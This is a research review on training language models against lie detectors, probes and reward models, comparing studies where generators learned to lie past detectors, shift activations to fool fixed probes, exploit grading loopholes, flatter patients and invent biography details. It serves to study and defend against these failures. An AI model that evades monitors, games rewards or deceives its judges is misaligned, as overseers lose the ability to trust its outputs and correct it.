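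A detector set to catch nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers. In the main experiment, this only made more work for the expensive labellers, who recognised that these answers were true. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version that treated every flagged answer as a lie, which would save about 48,600 expensive labels with a typical detector. Results were similar until the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Above that rate, deception began to rise again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the wrongly flagged truths gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model accounts for much of the rise.

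The detector scored most lies from the GRPO model in the first row of the table just low enough to pass, and it still scored many of them far higher than truthful answers. The training labels recorded only whether an answer had passed, so training put little pressure on the model to push its scores further below the threshold. A developer could therefore monitor the finished model with a lower threshold than the one used in labelling, which would catch many of these lies but also raise more false alarms.

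Cundy and Gleave repeated the GRPO experiment on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. All three sizes were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. But they tested the detector on the same kind of conversation it had learned from, and a 90% detection rate may not hold in other kinds. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published probes for truth, lying or deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well a probe separates lying from features that happened to accompany it in the examples. A generator could exploit those features much as spammers exploited innocent words.

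### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model is prompted to decide whether to keep, correct or withdraw it, and writes a short passage doing so. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores withdrawals. These scores become the reward after the original Gemma has checked that the passage is readable and specific.

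The reward therefore applied only to how the generator handled claims that a probe had already flagged. The generator earned no reward for making fewer false claims, or for making false claims that that probe would miss.

On 999 test questions, the original model made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer. The 58% reduction has three parts, which the counts from Prasad and colleagues' three training runs make easier to follow:

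| Stage | False claims left per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the 10 points in the second row come from the trained model by itself. The 35 points arise because the model reads each inserted correction before it continues, which can stop it from building on an earlier mistake and may make it more careful in general. Much of this effect does not depend on training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the untrained model's own corrections reduced later false claims by 24.9%. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model's overall reduction was about 31%. The rest of the 58% comes from training and from also using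 the probes to choose the best of 32 candidate corrections each time.

Imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning. When Prasad and colleagues trained the model to copy the example corrections and withdrawals they had used to train the probes, the overall reduction was 39%, and when writing on its own, the model made as many false claims as before. They ran this comparison only once.

### Did the generator fool the probes?

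The probes rewarded successful corrections, so the success rate of corrections is the most informative figure. Before training, the model successfully corrected or withdrew 17% of the false claims that the probe flagged, compared with 52% after training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, judged success by searching the web, so most of this improvement would not have appeared if the generator had only learned to score well on the probes.

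However, Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini, with the same instructions, to label the probes' training data. The evaluation can therefore reveal a probe's mistakes only when Gemini does not make the same ones. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of unsupported correction, the probes would learn to reward it and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, but do not report how often Gemini was wrong.

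They also checked whether the model had become more truthful by saying less. It had not, since it made 63.6 factual claims per answer before training and 63.4 after. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, but that drop accounts for only a small part of the reduction. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems unchanged.

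Prasad and colleagues also tested the probes after training by using them to choose among the trained model's corrections. The probes read the activations of either the frozen original model, as during training, or the trained model. In both cases, the chosen passages corrected about 23% of the flagged false claims and withdrew about 32%. The flagging probe caught about 61% of false claims when it read the trained model's activations, compared with 62% before training. This fixed judge lost little accuracy, contrary to the first prediction from spam, though training had put no pressure on it.

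Training did have one harmful effect. The flagging probe sometimes flags a true claim, which the model should then keep. The original model kept about 37% of such claims, and the trained model kept practically none. Keeping a claim earned no reward, while a readable and specific correction or withdrawal always earned some, so the model learned to correct or withdraw whatever was flagged. This fits the definition of evasion because it raised the reward while making the answer less accurate. The damage was limited to about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it.

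The generator also learned to withdraw false claims before it learned to correct them. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it was successfully withdrawing about half of the flagged false claims but correcting fewer than 3%, down from about 4% at the start. Prasad and colleagues had expected withdrawals to be easier to learn, so they had capped the reward for a withdrawal at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a correction, and added a penalty that grew when withdrawals made up more than 40% of the total. By the end of training, the generator was correcting about 16% of the flagged claims and withdrawing about 36%.

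A judge that read only text did much worse. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues rewarded the generator using Gemma's written scores, and the generator made more false claims than before. They attribute this to Gemma's poor judgment and did not repeat the expensive run with the final method. They also compared the two judges without training the generator, by having each choose the best of 256 corrections from the original model. The probes' choices resolved about 34% of the flagged claims, while choices based on Gemma's written scores resolved 22%. The activations evidently contain information about which corrections are good that is missing from the written scores.

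### Explaining the opposite outcomes

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle why their results differ.

| | Cundy and Gleave | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for a falsehood that passes | Twice that of the truth | No deliberate bonus |
| Whose activations the probe read | The original model's | The original model's |
| Samples used in on-policy training | 150,000 | About 11.8 million |
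| Weight on the KL penalty (β) | 0.1 by default | 0.02 |
| Where the truth was | In the prompt | In the model's memory, if anywhere |
| Type of probe | Linear, reading the end of the answer | Attention-based, reading the whole passage |

The difference in incentives is the most plausible explanation. Cundy and Gleave rewarded the generator extra for lies that went undetected, much as a spammer earns money from sales pitches that get past the filter. Prasad and colleagues tried to reward only good corrections and honest withdrawals, so a falsehood could earn a reward only if a probe made a mistake. This is an inference, because neither study varied the reward for an undetected falsehood while keeping everything else the same.

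The position of the probe cannot explain the difference, since neither generator could directly alter the activations that produced the verdicts. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy with making it easier for their generator to change its behaviour than to trick the probes. The frozen copy did block one way of tricking them, but Cundy and Gleave's generator found another through its choice of words.

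The amount of training does not explain the difference in results either, at least when measured in samples. Prasad and colleagues used about 80 times as many samples as Cundy and Gleave. They also used a weaker KL penalty and replaced the reference model with the current one during training, which let the generator move further from its starting point. Cundy and Gleave did test the effect of optimization in their own setting, and found that weakening the penalty increased deception. Prasad and colleagues accept that their result might change with further training.

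The task probably mattered too. Cundy and Gleave's generator lied because lying earned more reward, even though the truth was always in the prompt, so generators do not simply learn whatever is easiest. Prasad and colleagues' generator often did not know the right answer, but it could still earn a reward by withdrawing the claim. That gave it an honest option, which a generator that must answer "When was she born?" may not have when it does not know. No experiment has tested whether this option made the difference by removing it.

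Probe design may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites a study by Gupta and Jenner in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade ordinary linear probes but not attention-based ones. The table shows the same pattern, although the probes there also differed in what they judged.

### Fixed and updated probes

A developer can instead run the probe on the generator's own activations, rather than on a frozen copy's, and use calculus to find how each weight should change to lower the probe's score. This gives far more precise feedback than the score alone, but it also creates a new way to evade the probe.

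*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested this on models that comply with harmful requests. A linear probe computes a score

z = w · h + b

where h is the vector of activations for a word, and w and b are the probe's weights. A positive score means the word belongs to a harmful answer. Training reduces the average of max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once every score is −1 or lower.

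The generator can achieve this without changing what it writes. Suppose words in harmful answers score +2 on average and words in harmless answers −2. If training shifts all activations so that every score falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe passes both kinds of answer. The averages are still 4 points apart, so a new probe could easily distinguish the two kinds.

The result was very similar when the researchers kept the probe's weights fixed. The probe's penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary. A fixed probe is therefore easy to evade when the generator controls the activations the probe reads. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this kind of evasion.

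Wehner and Fritz saw a weaker version of the problem when they trained a small model on toxic comments and penalized it through a fixed probe. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic answer above a random harmless one, was between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.97 after training without the penalty. New probes trained on the penalized model scored between 0.96 and 0.97. The penalty also had little effect on behaviour. Toxic answers rose from 22% to 35% with it and to 38% without it.

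Wehner and Fritz had better results with DPO, using a probe to choose the least and most toxic of five answers to each prompt. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC afterwards was still 0.98. This agrees with Cundy and Gleave's finding that off-policy training rarely leads to evasion. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy.

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers remedied this by updating the probe after every training step. The models then became much less harmful, and fresh probes could still detect harmfulness in their activations. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that it had to satisfy all at once. Its general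 abilities stayed about the same. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers considered the versions of each model that kept at least 95% of their general ability and picked the one that was most honest on those same 100 prompts.

Updating the probe resembles retraining a spam filter but does not require new labels. After each step, the researchers ran the same labelled answers through the current model and refitted the probe to the new activations. This works because the answers keep their meaning while the model's internal representation of them shifts. Refitting might not help against a generator that invents a new kind of lie, because the labelled answers would include no example of it. Lowd and Meek needed correctly labelled examples of the new disguises to restore their spam filters.

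Updated probes did not always produce the behaviour the researchers wanted. In the harmfulness experiments, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of requests. They often changed the subject or produced garbled text instead, because the probe could only penalize harmful answers, not specify good ones. In the honesty experiments, by contrast, the more honest model gave coherent answers that challenged false premises or disclosed facts the original model had concealed.

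The honesty runs were also very brief, lasting 30 steps with 16 prompts each, so the generator could learn from only about 480 answers. Fixed probes failed within 50 such steps, which shows how quickly a generator can evade a probe when it receives such precise feedback. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves open whether updated probes would survive stronger optimization.

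## Experiments that vary the judge's errors or update it

Cundy and Gleave's generator kept lying even when the lie detector caught most lies, apparently because it had learned which lies the detector missed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides a direct test of this explanation by comparing judges whose errors follow a pattern with judges whose errors are random.

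### Three tasks with loopholes

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on programming problems, patients' medical questions and short biographies of famous people. They ran each condition ten times, with the training questions in a different order each time. Every task had a loophole that let the model score well without doing what the task was meant to teach.

| Task | Intended reward | Loophole |
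|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 points for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | A flaw in the marking can give full marks to a program that does not work |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 points for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own guess |
| Biographies | Points for the share of claims that are true, the number of claims and the quality of the writing | The number of claims counts double, and false claims count too |

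Wong and colleagues then tried two judges, each of which took points away from answers it flagged as using the loophole. One was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, which rated each answer from 0 to 10. The other was a probe that read the generator's own activations and had been trained on examples of deception in other settings. On the programming task, the generator still learned to use the loophole in most runs with either judge.

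### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues could also label every program correctly, because they had built the loophole themselves. To simulate judges that were 90% and 70% accurate, they reversed a random 10% and 30% of the correct labels. The simulated judges prevented cheating and let the model learn to solve problems at least as well as real judges whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

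To explain how well the simulated judges did, Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for cheating with the average reward for an honest attempt. A program that exploits the flaw earns 3.5 points, and the penalty for a flagged program is 3 points. A 90% accurate judge flags nine cheating programs in ten, which costs 2.7 points on average and leaves 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points for compiling. At the stage when cheating usually took off, it also solved the problem about 35% of the time, which adds 1.05. The judge wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, at an average cost of 0.3. That leaves 1.25 points, so honesty pays better. (The paper describes the wrongly flagged attempts as correct ones, but its figure of 1.25 fits only if the judge flags a tenth of all honest attempts.)

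The same sum works for other judges. Let T be the share of cheating programs that the judge flags, F the share of honest attempts that it flags, and s the share of problems that the generator solves. Since the penalty equals the reward for a solution, honesty pays better when

T − F > 1 − s

The left side is Youden's index, which also determined the outcome in the model of Rad and colleagues. When s is 35%, the index has to exceed 0.65.

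| Judge | Cheating flagged (T) | Honest attempts flagged (F) | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the rewards in the first row come from Wong and colleagues. The rewards in the other rows come from applying the same calculation to the judges' error rates before training.

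Comparing the language-model judge with the 90% accurate judge was less fair than their accuracy figures suggest. The language-model judge was 86% accurate, but mostly because it rarely flagged honest programs. It missed a third of the cheating, so it was a weaker deterrent from the start. The comparison with the 70% accurate judge is better evidence. Under that judge, cheating should have earned more than twice as much reward as honesty, while under the language-model judge the two should have earned about the same. If only error rates mattered, the language-model judge would have prevented more cheating than the 70% accurate one, but it did no better.

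If a judge flags 90% of cheating programs and its misses are random, every kind of cheating program earns 0.8 points on average, so training doesn't favor one kind over another. A different judge might always miss one style of cheating program and always flag the rest. If that style makes up 10% of cheating programs at first, this judge also flags 90% of them. But programs in the style it misses earn 3.5 points every time, far more than honest programs earn, so each update to the generator makes them more common. Once all cheating programs are in that style, the unchanged judge flags none of them.

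### Why accuracy before training predicts poorly

A judge's accuracy is an average over a particular set of answers, and training changes which answers the generator gives. Wong and colleagues compared four language models as judges on the programming task. Before training, two of them, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were both 85 to 86% accurate and flagged 67% of cheating programs. The generator solved 12.7% of the test problems after training against Qwen3 235B and 19.4% after training against GLM 5.1. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though four judges are too few to be sure of the pattern. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

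A generator that learns to fool one judge can also fool others. In three of the runs against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges on the same answers dropped by 30–34%, even though the generator never trained against them. This weakens the evidence from factuality experiments that relied on a second language model to check the results, and makes the human check in the Tencent experiment more valuable.

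Better training data improved the probe but did not reliably prevent the generator's activations from shifting. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe, which was 93.5% accurate, on answers from three earlier runs in which the generator had cheated. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as judge, the generator did not learn to cheat, and its activations did not shift away from the probe. In seven runs with other random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed cheating. But the same text scored 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the probe read the trained generator's activations instead of the original model's, a shift about as large as with the ordinary probe. Prasad and colleagues had ruled out such a shift by reading activations from a frozen copy of the model.

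### How strongly to apply the judge

A weak penalty has little effect, because cheating still increases the generator's reward. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties prevented more cheating but also shifted the generator's activations further from the probe. In the most extreme setting, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for solving the problem. In 40% of those runs, the generator stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that the probe did not flag. Wong and colleagues also review earlier studies in which training against monitors sometimes taught models to conceal misbehaviour.

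Developers can also leave flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them, which gives the generator less information about what the judge flags. With probes, this prevented the shift in activations, though the generator could still learn kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. With language-model judges, it made no difference. The probe results support the prediction that more feedback makes evasion easier.

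Leaving out the answers labeled as cheating failed in four of ten runs, even when the labels were perfect. The labels counted a program as cheating only if it successfully exploited the flaw and did not also solve the problem. Failed attempts to cheat stayed in the training data, as did attempts by programs that also solved the problem, and the generator learned to cheat from them. A truthfulness judge could have a similar gap if it flagged invented quotations only when they supported a false conclusion.

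The formula suggests that giving the generator easier problems, which raises s, could also make honesty earn more than cheating. At s = 50%, Youden's index has to exceed only 0.5, and the language-model judge, at about 0.64, would meet that threshold. Wong and colleagues found less cheating with easier problems, even without a judge. The generator learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hardest problems but in only six of ten on the easiest, and doubling the length of training on the easiest problems made little difference. The formula cannot explain why cheating fell without a judge, since cheating then always earns the full 3.5 points. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers reinforce the habit of solving problems before the generator discovers the flaw. This would be an example of the head start for truth that Shang and colleagues described in theory.

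### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the judges for the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold so that the judges caught more cheating, and replaced some of the hardest questions with easier ones. They also either switched to a more capable language model or, with the probe, left flagged answers out of training instead of penalizing them.

In the medical task, each patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. A model that always agrees earns 1 point when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, or 0.75 on average. The untrained model was right only about 25% of the time, so agreeing was a much better policy. Wong and colleagues call sycophancy suboptimal here, but that is true only for a model that would be right more than 75% of the time on its own.

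The original probe did not reduce sycophancy. The redesigned version reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the loophole, and made answers to neutral questions only 1.2 points less accurate. The redesigned language-model judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing accuracy. A test before training would not have shown that the new probe settings were better. Lowering the threshold changed the probe's accuracy only from 62% to 61%, while the share of sycophantic answers it flagged rose from 18% to 75% and the share of other answers it flagged rose from 10% to 48%. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in a spam filter, but in training the generator only loses one example per false alarm.

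The biography task is the most relevant to truthfulness judges. A claim checker compared each biography with the start of the person's Wikipedia article, and human reviewers agreed with 88.5% of its verdicts in a sample. The reward rose with the number of claims, up to 15.

| Training | Claims per biography (at most 15) | Share of claims supported | Writing quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 23% | 0.47 |
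| Without the loophole | 5.6 | 49% | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no added judge | 14.4 | 11% | 0.39 |
| Original language-model judge | 14.0 | 9% | 0.33 |
| Redesigned language-model judge | 6.0 | 32% | 0.55 |
| Original probe | 14.0 | 10% | 0.35 |
| Redesigned probe | 13.2 | 11% | 0.37 |

With the loophole, the generator filled its biographies with invented details. This could raise its reward even if the claim checker made no mistakes. For example, if a biography has 4.5 claims and about one is true, adding ten false claims reduces the share of true claims from 23% to about 7%. That lowers the reward by 0.16 points, but the extra detail adds 1.33. Chen and colleagues avoided this by counting only supported claims in their reward for detail.

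Without the double weight, the model would still have had an incentive to invent details. Ten false claims would still have earned 0.67 points for detail, and even with all three parts weighted equally, the invented biographies had slightly higher total scores than those from training without the loophole (1.46 compared with about 1.40). The model trained without the loophole did not learn that strategy in its 200 steps. Wong and colleagues point out that true details would have earned more than false ones, but a model this small may not know fifteen facts about each person.

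The redesigned language-model judge almost eliminated biographies that made many claims with very low accuracy, reducing their share by 86.2 percentage points. However, only 32% of the claims in the remaining biographies had support, compared with 49% in training without the loophole. The redesigned probe reduced the share of such low-accuracy biographies by only about 9 points. It had caught 68% of them in tests before training but caught only about 30% of the ones that emerged during training, a loss of accuracy that the spam record predicts for a fixed judge.

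All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers understood completely. A real truthfulness judge would make mistakes that are more varied and harder to label.

### Retraining the judge once

Lowd and Meek successfully retrained their spam filters on disguised mail, but never searched the retrained filters for new good words. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) in effect ran that search on a reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

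In one study, researchers trained a reward model on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies to patients, then trained a generator on its scores. The scores kept rising, but the generator's results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The generator had developed patterns that the reward model scored highly. For example, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay" by the end of training.

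Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 new pairs of replies to the original 30,000 and trained the reward model again. They labelled the new pairs automatically, without psychologists. In an earlier run, one language model had written descriptions of the generator's bad habits, and another had checked each reply for them. A reply counted as better than another reply to the same conversation if it had none of these habits and a high score from the old reward model, and the other reply had at least one of the habits.

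The retrained reward model was no harder to exploit. As a new generator trained on it, the scores rose, but the test results again peaked and then declined, mostly because of habits that were not on the list. The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The retraining labels were weaker than those in Lowd and Meek's experiment because they depended partly on the judgment of the reward model that needed correcting.

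Baldo and colleagues had more success when they left the reward model alone and corrected the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent answers and could add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. Each penalty stayed until the habit disappeared from the answers. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2 also graded the test, but the advantage was about as large when a different model graded it. MindEval measures conversation quality, so the experiment does not show whether the method would keep out false claims.

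### Retraining throughout training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step. The generator solved mathematics problems with known answers, and the reward model compared each solution with the known answer. A simple program identified correct solutions for training the reward model. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it missed 37% of the correct solutions because of how they presented the answer. At each step, a language model altered an accepted solution to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the original above the altered copy.

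With a fixed reward model, the generator's scores jumped to nearly 1 during training, but its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from about 55% to 29%. (The paper gives 38.9% instead of 29%, but its five results average 29.2%.) With the updated reward model, accuracy rose to 58.0%. A second generator showed the same contrast.

The reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% during these updates. Baldo and colleagues' reward model also had nearly the same accuracy before and after retraining, but it remained easy to exploit. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore did not distinguish the update that worked from the one that did not. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on training video generators, argues that a reward model's main problem is its lack of labelled examples of the unusual outputs that optimization leads to, rather than its inaccuracy.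 A fixed test does not contain those outputs either, which could explain why accuracy on it did not separate the two updates.

The updated reward model did only slightly better than the program that supplied its labels. When Hong and colleagues used the program's verdicts directly as the reward, the generator reached 57.5%. A developer who can already recognise correct answers reliably gains little from also training a judge. For an open-ended biography, the labels would have to come from people or from a search for evidence.

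### Gains over several rounds

One successful update does not show whether the judge can keep up with the generator. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle four times. In each round, they had the current generator answer 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model label the answers. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels, and trained the generator against it for 6,000 steps.

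In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and was below zero at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These results are a best case for retraining because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

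Two choices made a large difference. The first was to train each reward model on all the data collected so far, which worked better than using only the latest round. This resembles the advice from spam filtering to keep old examples, but much of the benefit seems to have come from having more data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new examples without increasing the total, the result was only slightly better than with new examples alone.

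The other choice was where the generator started each round, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Generators that continued from the previous round often kept the bad behavior they had already learned, and a better reward model could not correct it. Spam filter operators could not make spammers forget a trick, but a developer can discard a generator that has learned to fool the judge, correct the judge and train a fresh copy of the original model.

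Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), had already tested a version of this cycle in which the generator deliberately tries to mislead the judge. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The researchers instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They checked correctness against known answers. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.

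The verifiers became harder to fool over five rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new provers that were always sneaky. These provers fooled a verifier with about a hundredth of their computing power before it had seen any sneaky solutions, but none fooled it in later rounds within 8,000 steps. They could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of their computing power until the fourth round.

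A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, developers should be careful about using a copy of the generator as its truthfulness judge.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged its work more reliably. But it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for the verifier, to try to avoid this loss of accuracy.

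### Adversarial training without new labels

The successful cycles of retraining all used correct labels, either from known answers or from a gold model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried retraining without such labels. They trained an attacker to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. Such an answer was probably unlike anything in the first model's training data, so they presumed it was bad. They paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary answers from the original generator, marked the ordinary answer as better in each pair, and retrained the first reward model on the pairs.

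They also checked the presumption by attacking three leading reward models and asking people to compare 50 pairs of answers for each. People agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. So for two of the three models, roughly a fifth of the automatic labels may have been wrong.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds helped little. Generators trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. The whole process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

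These gains lasted against one type of attack. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker finds only errors on which the reward models disagree. Like an ensemble, it misses errors the judges share. The method could remove strange answers that only one judge likes, such as the answers with missing punctuation that one of the three reward models overrated, but not a plausible wrong date that both judges accept. In their survey, Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern that updating the judge and the generator together may lead them into a new and less obvious form of the same problem.
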